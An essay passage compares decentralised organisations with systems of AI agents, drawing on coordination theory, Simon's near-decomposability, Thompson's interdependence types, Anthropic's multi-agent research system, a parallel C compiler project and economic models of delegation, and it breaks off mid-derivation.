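# Decentralised organisations as a model for systems of AI agents

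## Describing organisations and AI agent systems in the same terms

In a decentralised organisation, many members make decisions that a single head could in principle make for all of them. Retail chains and armies work this way to some degree, since the person on the spot decides within limits set by someone higher up. Computer scientists borrowed the idea in the late 1970s for groups of programs that work on one problem, and people who now build systems of AI agents have arrived at much the same arrangement. Checking whether lessons about organisations also hold for software requires terms that mean the same thing for both.

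### Agents, principals and discretion

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that observes its surroundings, decides and acts. A person is one, and so is a sales department if one treats it as a unit. An AI agent is a language model (a program that, after training on a vast body of text, produces text in reply to text) working in a loop with tools and memory. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, give the loop a compact notation. One step is

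y = a(C)

where C is the context, meaning everything the model has in front of it at that moment: the request, its notes, the results of earlier steps. The action a may be a stretch of reasoning, the use of a tool such as a search engine, or a check on earlier steps, and y is what comes out. A second operation then writes the result back into the context:

Cₖ₊₁ = a′ₖ(Cₖ, yₖ₊₁, g, t)

Here k counts the steps, g is the goal, and t is a tool. The loop repeats until a stopping condition is met. A plain call to a language model runs only the first line, once. The second line matters more for groups of agents, because one AI agent influences another largely by putting text into its context.

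We can compare a builders' merchant that has a head office and twelve branches, each in a different town, with an AI system that has to write a report on the building trade in those towns. In the AI system, one agent, the orchestrator, assigns each town to another agent, called a worker, and combines the twelve pieces at the end.

The principal is the person or agent for whom another agent does a task. Head office is the principal of the branch manager, and the orchestrator is the principal of its workers. The orchestrator's own principal is the user who asked for the report, just as head office answers to the firm's owners. Delegation means giving another agent a task together with the authority to make some of the decisions in it. If head office sends out a price list and the branches charge those prices, it has handed over the selling but has not delegated pricing. If the branch manager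 may take up to ten per cent off for a good customer, head office has delegated a small part of the pricing. That discount is part of the manager's discretion, the range of choices an agent may make without asking. A worker in the AI system might have discretion over which sources to search and when it has found enough, but none over spending money.

Malone (1988), in the MIT paper *What is Coordination Theory?*, defines coordination as the extra information processing that several connected actors perform and that a single actor with the same goals would not. For example, twelve people or programs that each write about one town have to agree on a format, while one analyst writing about all twelve does not. The coordination cost is the messages, time and conflicts that go into fitting the parts together. In AI systems it also includes tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers usually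 meter and bill a model's use. Malone adds that the observer chooses the units. An observer can treat a branch of fifteen people as one actor or as fifteen, and can judge a market by how well it allocates goods even though no trader has that goal.

Coordination is centralised when one agent plans, assigns, reviews and combines the work of the others, as the orchestrator does. It is decentralised when the agents doing the work decide among themselves who does what and how to combine the results. For example, two branches might agree by telephone which of them will supply a building site halfway between their towns. AI workers can coordinate through a shared record, such as a message board or file store that they all read and write, where each worker claims a town that nobody has taken yet. Most real arrangements combine centralised and decentralised coordination.

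### Spreading the work without spreading the authority

People use "decentralised" to mean at least three things: many agents sharing the work, many agents having the authority to make decisions, and order arising with nobody in charge. A system can have the first without the other two.

Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, separates doing tasks from deciding about them. He considers two kinds of decision: which tasks the organisation should do and who should do each one. Either kind can be made by one manager or by several, however widely the work itself is spread. For example, a merchant with twelve branches has centralised decisions if its head office sets every price and places every order. Decisions are decentralised in what Malone calls a product hierarchy, where each division has its own marketing, engineering and other functions. The divisions usually follow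 product lines but can also follow regions. The executive office may set long-range direction but ordinarily stays out of daily operations, and a breakdown in one division need not affect the others.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) describes an experiment that separates authority from the division of work unusually cleanly. Two teams of AI agents had the same five roles: researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager. Each team wrote one business report on each of 43 laptops. The teams had the same worker instructions, tools and data, and for each laptop they used the same language models in the same roles. In one team, the manager could reject a piece of work and require its author to revise it, at most twice per report. In the other, the manager passed work along a fixed sequence and could only comment. Because the teams differed only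 in this one link of authority, a description of how many agents each had and what work each agent did would not distinguish them.

Self-organisation is a stronger condition than either. *Can Leaders Count on Self-Organisation?*, an article in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, classifies systems by how influence is structured. In a decentralised organisation, many people hold influence, but hiring, incentives, norms and rules of procedure still shape what everybody does. A self-organising system has none of these shared controls, and patterns come only from each member's response to its neighbours, as when a flock of birds turns. The software company Valve is often cited as a leaderless firm because its employees pick their own projects and form their own teams. The article classifies it as decentralised because the founder helped to design the arrangement and still influences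 it through hiring. It also classifies markets as decentralised, because they depend heavily on courts, contracts and currency. Decentralised autonomous organisations, which replace managers with votes weighted by holdings of a blockchain token, belong to the same class. According to the article, evidence from thousands of them shows influence becoming concentrated again among a few large holders.

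The article gives managers who admire ant colonies a good reason for caution. Local rules produce useful order among ants because colonies with bad rules died out. A firm's rules haven't gone through this selection, so people who interact locally without a common structure may duplicate effort or become paralysed just as easily as they produce anything useful.

Computer scientists use slightly different criteria. Kota, Gibbins and Jennings, in *Decentralised Approaches for Self-Adaptation in Agent Organisations*, require three properties: no control from outside, continuous change while the system runs, and no central control within it. Their example is a university network. A computer in the graphics laboratory needs map data on Seoul from a machine in the geography laboratory, but that machine's owner switches it off and goes on holiday. The graphics computer requests the data through a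 neighbouring computer, which fetches it from a second geography machine and passes it back, filling its own memory with large files. The graphics computer and the second geography machine should detect this and set up a direct link, then drop the link when the Seoul project finishes.

In simulations, cooperative agents that revised their links in pairs, using only their own history of dealings, achieved 70 to 90 per cent of the performance of an idealised central allocator. Every agent followed the same revision method, which the researchers had written. A common design of that kind seems to count as global influence under INSEAD Knowledge's criterion, while Kota and colleagues call the system self-organising because nobody steers it once it is running. The criterion is not entirely sharp, since birds in a flock presumably share their rules too. A more practical test is whether anyone could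 change the rules for all the agents at once. Nobody could do so for ants, but whoever writes the AI agents' instructions, chooses the model and grants access to tools could do so for them. A group of AI agents without an orchestrator is therefore decentralised but, in the strict sense, hardly ever self-organising.

### Four decades of comparison

The computer scientist Mark Fox, then at Carnegie Mellon University, was among the first to develop the comparison. In a 1981 paper, he treated distributed computer systems as analogous to human organisations and applied management theory to them, using task complexity, uncertainty and scarce resources to decide how to distribute a system. In 1979 he had sorted hierarchies into types that were still used in Horling and Lesser's *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (2005). A simple hierarchy puts all authority in one agent at the top.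 In a uniform hierarchy, each level makes the decisions for which it has the information and authority, and passes the rest up. In a multi-divisional hierarchy, each division has full control of its product, and a higher body assesses results and offers guidance without taking part in the division's decisions. The builders' merchant could adopt any of the three forms with its existing branches.

Computer systems have also shaped ideas about firms. Malone and his collaborators built a system called Enterprise that let office workstations share tasks over a network. It drew on the contract net protocol, a scheme in which computers announce tasks and bid for them. While designing it, they noticed that each layout resembled a familiar kind of organisation. If every machine announces its tasks to all the others, the network is like a decentralised market. If a broker machine tracks which machines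 are free and assigns the work, it is like a centralised market. If there is one broker for printers and another for fast arithmetic, it is like a firm with functional departments. If the machines share nothing, it is like a firm whose divisions each keep their own staff. Because the bidding computers had to exchange descriptions of tasks as well as prices, Malone also concluded that the economists' view that prices carry all the information buyers and sellers need can hold only for standard goods.

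Malone's 1986 model defines these similarities formally and compares organisational structures on three costs: production, measured by processing capacity and delay; coordination, measured by the links and messages needed to assign tasks; and vulnerability, the expected cost when a processor fails. Malone compares the model to a "frictionless plane", and it leaves out a lot. Tasks have only a type and a duration, and processors either work or break down, so the model can't represent a branch manager who understands an order but only half follows it.

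Kathleen Carley and Les Gasser surveyed the subject, known by the end of the 1990s as computational organization theory, in a chapter of the textbook *Multiagent Systems*, edited by Weiss (1999). They explain organisations as a way to overcome the limits of individual agents, who can think only so much, be in only one place, last only so long and do only what their legal position allows. The first limit easily carries over to AI agents, since a context has a finite size. The legal limit does not, at least not in the same form, because a group of AI agents lacks the legal standing that a company has apart from its staff. Carley and Gasser also report that field studies, laboratory experiments on human groups, simulations and mathematical analysis all show that no structure performs best under all conditions. The best structure depends on the task, the abilities and training of the agents,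 how fast the environment changes, legal constraints, and whether the goal is accuracy or low cost.

Horling and Lesser reach the same conclusion after surveying the organisational forms researchers had tried in software. The table shows five of them, with the benefits and drawbacks the survey lists and an example from the builders' merchant.

| Form | In the builders' merchant | Benefit | Drawback |
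|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Head office instructs, branches carry out and report | Suits many kinds of task; copes with scale | Brittle; bottlenecks and delays |
| Holarchy (nested units, each partly autonomous) | Branches receive targets and choose how to meet them | Uses the autonomy of each unit | Overall performance is hard to predict |
| Federation | A regional desk matches orders to branches | Members can come and go easily | The go-between becomes a bottleneck |
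| Market | Branches bid for large orders | Good at allocating work | Collusion; complex allocation decisions |
| Matrix | A lorry driver answers to the branch manager and to the head of transport | Shares scarce resources | Conflicting orders |

One system in the survey, by Yadgar and others, shows why the best form of organisation depends on the situation. A hierarchy of agents combined readings from thousands of sensors to track moving targets. Having few levels made the tracking more accurate because the data was merged fewer times, but having many levels left each agent with far less to compute. The better choice depends on whether accuracy or computing power is scarcer. The survey's wider ranking of organisational forms is less reliable than this result, because it compares systems that different groups built for different purposes, without a common test.

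### What language models changed

All of this work took for granted how a component would respond to authority. In the older systems, as Agachan and colleagues point out, a programmer had fixed that response in code. A component received a task and returned a result. When the worker is a language model, an order passes on the task and also changes the text the worker writes. Suppose the orchestrator tells the worker on the seventh town that the claims in its section sound too strong. An older program would have rerun a procedure or returned an error, but a language model may correct a real mistake or weaken sentences that were right.

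In one respect this brings AI systems closer to the merchant's branches, where nobody expected an instruction to produce exactly one response. The reasons for the response are different, though. A branch manager who ignores head office may lose a bonus or a job. In the experiment of Agachan and colleagues, a worker that ignored the manager's directive would have faced no penalty, so any obedience came from the way the model responds to authoritative instructions. Theories of human teams can also assume that a member who defers to the leader has changed her mind, but a language model may comply without any such change. Agachan and colleagues conclude that we can't assume the older results still hold. That seems right for findings about supervision and review. Malone's calculations about messages and delays probably hold up better, because they never depended on how a worker responds to an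 order.

Systems of AI agents have spread quickly and cost little to run. Zhao and colleagues ran keyword searches on an index of scientific papers in September 2026 and found that the number of publications on language-model agents grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Agachan and colleagues generated all 86 of their reports, each from a team of five agents, in about six hours for an estimated $47.71, or about 55 cents a report.

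## Dividing work into parts that can proceed separately

Adding another AI agent is cheap, but it helps only if that agent can do part of the work without constantly consulting the others. How much an agent can be left to decide also depends on how separate its work is. Suppose each branch of the builders' merchant has its own lorry. A branch manager can then move a delivery from Tuesday to Thursday without affecting the other branches. If four branches share a lorry, the same decision disrupts three other managers' plans, so either head office has to set a timetable or the four managers have to keep consulting each other. The managers are just as capable when they share a lorry, but there is much less they can safely decide alone.

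### Near-decomposability

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the standard account of when a system can be divided into nearly independent parts. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak, though not negligible, between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

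Let rᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. The rate is large if the two cubicles share a partition inside one room, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they share no wall. If we list the cubicles room by room in a table, all the large rates fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every rate outside the blocks is below some small number ε. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building's long-run temperatures.

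Simon thought that departmental boundaries in an organisation work much like the walls between rooms, because most people deal with one superior, a few subordinates and a limited number of colleagues. In a branch of the builders' merchant, the counter staff and the yard staff talk all day. Events in other towns affect them mainly through totals, such as how much money the firm has left for stock. The aggregate property makes delegation practical, because head office can follow each branch through a few figures and leave the rest to the manager. If the branches share lorries, staff and customers, ε is no longer small and head office needs more than a few figures to follow each branch.

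### The watchmaker calculation

Nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though they make up very few of the systems one could imagine. Simon explains this with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by phone calls from customers. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each (100 small, 10 large and the watch itself), but when he is interrupted he loses only the assembly he is working on.

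Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent at each step. Simon estimates that Tempus will take about 4,000 times as long per watch, and he gets there by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each one that Tempus completes, which gives 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about 5, which gives 20.
- Tempus finishes only about 44 attempts in a million, whereas Hora finishes nine in ten, which gives about 20,000.

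We can also calculate the expected number of steps exactly. Let Eₙ be the expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of n pieces, counting the steps that an interruption spoils. The watchmaker needs Eₙ₋₁ steps to get n − 1 pieces together and one more step for the last piece. With probability p, an interruption spoils that step and he is back at the beginning:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ

Starting from E₀ = 0, this gives

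Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p

If a watch has 1,000 parts and the chance of interruption at each step is 1%, Tempus needs about 2,316,000 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps per assembly, or about 1,174 for the 111 assemblies in a watch. Tempus therefore needs about 2,000 times as many steps as Hora, which is half of Simon's estimate.

The discrepancy comes from the figure of 5 parts for Hora. That is about right for interrupted attempts, but Simon in effect applies it to every attempt. Nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and a successful attempt takes ten steps, so the average over all attempts is about 9.6 steps. The figure of 100 steps per attempt is accurate for Tempus because he almost never finishes. Correcting Hora's figure nearly halves Hora's advantage.

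The interruption rate matters far more than this correction. At one interruption in 1,000 steps, the same formula gives about 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. Below roughly one in 5,000, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora must also join his subassemblies and so makes 1,110 additions for a watch of 1,000 parts. How finely a job should be divided therefore depends on how reliably one worker can complete the whole job alone.

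Language models bring a further reason to divide work, since they can do worse as their context fills up. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs this against the cost of passing work on. Take each further step an agent performs in an already long context, and measure how much worse it does than an agent starting afresh. Let A∞ be the total of these avoidable losses over an indefinitely long job, and h the cost of one handoff. In the model, dividing the job into parts of some size beats a single agent if and only if

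A∞ > h

and then only once the job is long enough. The paper uses this condition to explain a disagreement among researchers. Some had proved that a single agent with the same information and budget always does at least as well as a group. That is true if a long context does no harm, and the people who found that dividing work helps were looking at cases where it does.

Hora knows when the phone has rung, but an AI agent that takes a wrong step may well carry on without detecting it, so a finished part is stable only if something has checked it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that takes both division and checking to the limit. It gives every step of a task to a separate call to the model, runs error correction on each step, and discards answers whose form suggests that something has gone wrong. Cutting the task this finely creates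 as many places where it can fail as there are steps, but each step is small enough to check with little computation.

Simon's second example shows how much checking helps. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs only about 500, because he can finish one dial before moving to the next. Simon concludes that in problem solving, a recognisable sign of progress plays the same role as a stable subassembly.

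### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal work

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts interact, but the direction in which work flows between them also matters. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three patterns in his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*. The table gives their definitions from *Interdependence* (Victor and Blackburn, 1987), with examples from the builders' merchant and the usual means of coordination.

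| Interdependence | What passes between units | In the builders' merchant | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Nothing; each unit contributes separately to the whole | Twelve branches sell in twelve towns | Common rules |
| Sequential | One unit's output is the next unit's input | The yard cuts the timber, then a driver delivers it | Schedules |
| Reciprocal | Each unit's output comes back to it by way of the others | A kitchen designer and a fitter keep revising one plan in response to each other | Mutual adjustment |

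Pooled work is the easiest to divide among separate workers. If twelve AI workers each cover one town and one of them fails, the other eleven pieces are still good. Sequential work can also be divided, but on a single job most of the workers spend their time waiting, and a mistake at the start affects everything that follows. Reciprocal work is the hardest to divide, because neither worker can finish without seeing what the other has just done.

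Thompson proposed that organisations group jobs to reduce the effort of coordination (Nickols, 2019, *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*). They first put reciprocally dependent jobs together in a local group that is "conditionally autonomous". Where there are no reciprocal ties, they do the same for sequentially dependent jobs, and where there are neither, they group similar jobs under standard rules. If reciprocal ties still run between departments, the organisation sets up a task force. Under this scheme, the kitchen designer and the fitter should have joint discretion over the plan, because if each had separate authority over half of it, the two halves wouldn't fit together.

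*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020) describes the classic approach, in which managers put the most tightly connected subtasks into one job so that one person could handle the connections without coordinating with anyone else. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is keeping those subtasks in one context.

Thompson's types are only a ranking, though. Victor and Blackburn repeat an awkward question from two earlier critics, McCann and Galbraith: do three pooled relationships amount to more or less interdependence than one reciprocal relationship? Nothing in Thompson's scheme gives an answer. Victor and Blackburn propose an index of how far one unit depends on another:

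dependence = (F² + B²)/(R² + B² + F²)

F stands for results that the other unit controls outright, B for results that depend on the two units matching their actions, and R for results the unit controls itself. The index runs from 0 for complete independence to 1 for complete dependence. A sales manager who is paid by sales volume and needs the credit manager's approval for every order scores 1. The index is less precise than it looks, because its inputs are managers' own estimates of what each outcome is worth to them, but it does at least treat dependence as a matter of degree.

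Some AI systems now sort work in a similar way before dividing it. *EffGen* (2026) describes a system that scores a request's complexity and estimates which subtasks depend on others. It runs independent subtasks in parallel and simple chains in sequence, combines the two when the dependencies are more tangled, and gives the most complex requests to a manager agent with workers. The paper reports an 88 per cent success rate on 500 complex tasks. The scheme has no obvious place for reciprocal work, because even a mixture of parallel and sequential steps assumes that each subtask is finished when its output is passed on.

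### Anthropic's research system

Gathering information is often close to pooled work, and the AI company Anthropic built a product on that basis. Its *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that reads the user's question, makes a plan and starts several workers, typically three to five at once. Each worker searches the web in its own context and returns a condensed result. The orchestrator combines these results and either starts more workers or stops. A separate agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources.

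A system with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answer by dividing the list among its workers, whereas the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. Running workers and their tools in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent.

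In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many as a chat. A group therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. This makes the gain of 90.2 per cent hard to interpret, because some of it might also have come from letting the single agent work for longer. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance by itself. Anthropic takes this as support for its design, since separate contexts let a system use more tokens on a question than one agent could. That is reasonable for a question too large for one context. A better model can also help more than extra tokens. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the number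 of tokens Sonnet 3.7 could use.

Even when work looks pooled, someone has to define each worker's part. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the orchestrator gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The orchestrator had not told the workers which part each should cover, and they had no way to settle it among themselves. Anthropic considered the design a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other. It gave programming as an example, since most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

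### The parallel C compiler

Eight months later, in February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the same company, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can execute. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile a working version of Linux for three types of processor.

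Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent ran in an endless loop, choosing a task, finishing it, and starting again in a new session with an empty context. To claim a task, such as handling "if" statements, an agent wrote a small text file named after it into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the software that synchronised their copies of the code, forced the slower one to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded its own changes and removed its text file. The changes often conflicted, but the agents could usually resolve the conflicts.

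For a long time the tasks were close to pooled, because a compiler's test suite contains hundreds of small independent tests and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent moved on to a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, and tried to get it to compile.

The agents then got stuck on compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it is one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. The claim files helped little, because they stop two agents from taking the same task and here there was only one.

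Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly. He wrote a new test program that compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the remainder with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the remainder contained no bug. If it failed, the test program could compile some of those remaining files with GCC as well to narrow down the fault. The agents could then look for different bugs in different files. In terms of Simon's safe, each agent now got a click from its own dial, instead of the single signal for all the dials that testing the whole kernel had given.

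The parts were still only nearly separable. Some pairs of files worked individually but failed together, and Carlini needed a further method to find them. The agents also shared one body of code, and towards the end new features frequently broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to stop changes that damaged working code. The agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so he assigned one agent to merge duplicates. The finished compiler relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, and the code it produced with all optimisations on was slower than GCC's with all optimisations off.

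The division of work does not explain the whole result, since earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler. The remedy is also unusually hard to copy, because GCC already did the job that the agents were trying to do. A team designing something new has no finished version to swap in piece by piece. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises his view that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code. The kernel episode supports him, since Carlini, not the agents, got the work moving again by finding a better way to divide it.

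### How organisations and orchestrators learn where to divide

A firm usually works out how to divide its work over years. The builders' merchant may have tried sharing lorries between branches, listened to the complaints and bought more lorries. An orchestrator that receives a question has to guess how to divide the work in one pass, before any worker has found anything. It can use a familiar pattern, such as one worker per town, but it can't yet know that two of the towns share a supplier whose prices explain both markets.

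This contrast can be exaggerated. Raveendran and colleagues argue that in much present-day work, managers can't know all the connections between tasks in advance either, and new ones keep appearing during the work. Firms cope because employees partly design their own jobs. When employees notice that two people are doing the same thing, or that nobody is doing something necessary, they change who does what.

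Anthropic's research system can do some of this. The orchestrator can revise its plan and start new workers after each round of results. During a round, however, it can't redirect workers, and they can't tell each other when their work overlaps. The lasting lessons came from Anthropic's engineers. After early versions started as many as 50 workers for a simple question, they added rules to the orchestrator's instructions: one agent for a simple fact, two to four workers for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

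## Who should decide: local knowledge against central control

However well an organisation divides a job, someone still has to make the decisions within each part. The agent doing the work usually knows most about it, but its goals may differ slightly from its principal's, and it may ignore the harm its choices do to everyone else. At the builders' merchant, a branch manager knows which local builders are about to start on a housing estate. But he also earns a bonus on sales, and every pallet of bricks in his yard ties up money that another branch could have used.

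### Hayek on local knowledge

The classic argument for local decisions is about whole economies. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, observed that nobody has all the facts about people's wants and the means of meeting them. These facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces that separate people hold. If a single mind had them all, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic.

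Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with a humbler kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers will sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing about temporary opportunities.

This knowledge is hard to send to a central office, partly because it goes out of date. Hayek thought that economic problems arise only when something changes, and that goods keep flowing because people make small adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A central office also works with statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Head office may know that the firm has 400 pallets of bricks, but not that 60 of them are the wrong colour for the houses being built nearby. Hayek concluded that a planner would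 have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

The man on the spot still needs some information from elsewhere. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, other users of tin need to use less of it. They can respond to the higher price without knowing which of the two things happened. Hayek therefore treated the choice between central and local planning as a practical question of whether it is easier to get the scattered knowledge to one authority or to get each individual the extra information needed to coordinate with the others.

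This argument applies only partly to firms. Unlike a trader who misjudges the tin market, a branch manager who orders too many bricks loses the firm's money rather than his own, so head office has to consider what he wants as well as what he knows.

### A model of delegation

Economists study this problem with a model that one can solve by hand. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, use the standard version. Suppose a branch has room for 100 pallets of bricks, and let θ be the fraction of that space that it would be best for the firm to fill this month. The manager knows θ. Head office knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1, and regards every value as equally likely. If y is the fraction the branch actually fills, the losses are

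head office: (y − θ)²

manager: (y − θ − b)²

The number b is the manager's bias. With b = 0.1, he always wants ten pallets more than is best for the firm. The losses are squared distances, so an error of 20 pallets causes four times the loss of an error of 10.

If head office decides without consulting the manager, its best choice is to fill half the space. Its average loss is then the mean of (½ − θ)², which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

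Head office could instead ask the manager for θ and then decide. If it believed him, he would add 0.1 to every report and get what he wanted. Head office knows this and discounts what he says, which gives him a reason to exaggerate further. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the informed party in effect reports only which of several intervals θ lies in. When b = 0.1 there can be at most two intervals, so the manager can tell head office no more than whether θ is "low" or "high".

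To find the boundary a between them, note that head office responds to "low" with the middle of the lower interval, a/2, and to "high" with the middle of the upper one, (1 + a)/2. A manager whose θ is exactly a must find both equally good, so the amount he wants, a + b, has to lie halfway between them:

a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3. Head office sends 15 pallets when it hears "low" and 65 when it hears "high". A manager for whom 30 pallets would be best for the firm would like 40, which is 25 away from either. Head office's average loss is

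(a³ + (1 − a)³)/12 = 1/48 + b²

or about 0.031. That is much better than not asking, but the reports still leave out most of what the manager knows.

Under full delegation the manager orders the amount he prefers, y = θ + b. Every order is ten pallets too large for head office, whose loss is b² = 0.010. This is about a third of what head office loses when it asks the biased manager for advice and makes the decision itself. The manager also gains, because his average loss falls to zero. When he can only report, it is about 0.041, which is b² more than head office's.

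Head office can do slightly better still by delegating with a ceiling. Suppose the manager may choose any y up to c. He orders θ + b until that reaches the ceiling, and c whenever he would like more. Head office's average loss is then

L(c) = b²(c − b) + (b³ + (1 − c)³)/3

where the first term covers the months when the ceiling makes no difference and the second covers the months when it does. Raising the ceiling slightly changes the loss at the rate

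b² − (1 − c)²

which is zero when c = 1 − b. With b = 0.1 the ceiling is 90 pallets, and it restricts the manager when θ is above 0.8. In those months θ is 0.9 on average, so 90 pallets is also what head office would choose if it knew only that demand was high. The loss is b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.0087.

| Arrangement | Average loss to head office | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office decides without asking | 1/12 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
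| Head office decides after a two-message report | 1/48 + b², if b is below ¼; otherwise 1/12 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Manager decides freely | b² | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Manager decides up to a ceiling of 1 − b | b² − (4/3)b³ | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

The ceiling helps more when the bias is larger. At b = 0.3, full delegation is worse than an uninformed decision by head office, but delegation up to 70 pallets is much better than either. Once b reaches 0.5, the best ceiling is 50 pallets, and the branch gets exactly that many whatever the manager knows. Goltsman and colleagues proved that if the two sides can't pay each other, no other rule does better than the ceiling, even one that chooses the action partly at random.

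Full delegation beats the uninformed head office until b² reaches 1/12, or b ≈ 0.29. This threshold equals the standard deviation of θ, which measures how unsure head office is about the right number of pallets. If the right number could only lie between 40 and 60, head office's uncertainty would be a fifth as large, and full delegation would beat it only up to a bias of about 0.06. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, proved more generally that a principal does better to hand the decision to a better-informed agent than to ask for a report, unless the conflict between them is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

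Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the principal worse off, except when the conflict is extreme. A likely reason is that a manager who expects head office to refuse large orders chooses an order it will accept, so the order reflects local demand less closely.

For the same reason, delegation works only if head office lets the decision stand. When the manager orders 70 pallets, head office can work out that 60 would be best and will be tempted to cut the order. If it did so every month, he would start ordering 80, and they would be back to him exaggerating and head office discounting what he says.

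### When asking does as well as delegating

Dessein's result depends on the kind of decision. *Accept or Reject* analyses a principal who can only approve or refuse a project. It finds that, if the principal has no information of its own, asking the agent for a recommendation leads to the same outcome as letting the agent decide. The agent recommends every project it wants, and enough of these are good that the principal does best to agree. If the agent is more biased, more bad projects go through under either arrangement. This suggests that requiring approval for each request adds little protection if the approver knows only what the request says.

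The principal may also be able to control what the agent learns. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that this can reverse Dessein's ranking. In the brick example, suppose head office arranges for the manager to learn only which fifth of the range θ falls in (0 to 20 pallets, 20 to 40, and so on). If he learns that it is 40 to 60, his best guess is that the firm needs 50, and he would like 60. Reporting honestly gets him 50 and exaggerating by one band gets him 70. These are equally far from 60, so he gains nothing by lying. Head office then always knows the right band, and its average loss is 0.2²/12, or about 0.0033, less than half the loss with the best ceiling. The manager gives more useful advice when he is less informed because he can no longer exaggerate by a small amount.

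Agents often choose what to find out, and giving them authority can change that choice. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* shows this for an expert who either decides or advises. If he has the authority to decide, he learns which action would suit him best and takes it. If he can only advise, the decision maker discounts advice based on such information, which can lead the expert to gather facts that are equally useful to both of them. Comparisons of local and central control that treat the agent's knowledge as fixed miss this effect.

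### Decisions that affect each other

So far only one branch has ordered bricks. Now suppose that two neighbouring branches each choose a range of paving, somewhere on a scale from plain to ornate, and the firm saves on purchasing if the ranges are similar. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the choices that would suit local customers best. The firm's loss might be

(y₁ − θ₁)² + (y₂ − θ₂)² + δ(y₁ − y₂)²

where δ measures how much coordination matters. A head office that knew both θ₁ and θ₂ would keep only part of the difference between the branches:

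y₁ − y₂ = (θ₁ − θ₂)/(1 + 2δ)

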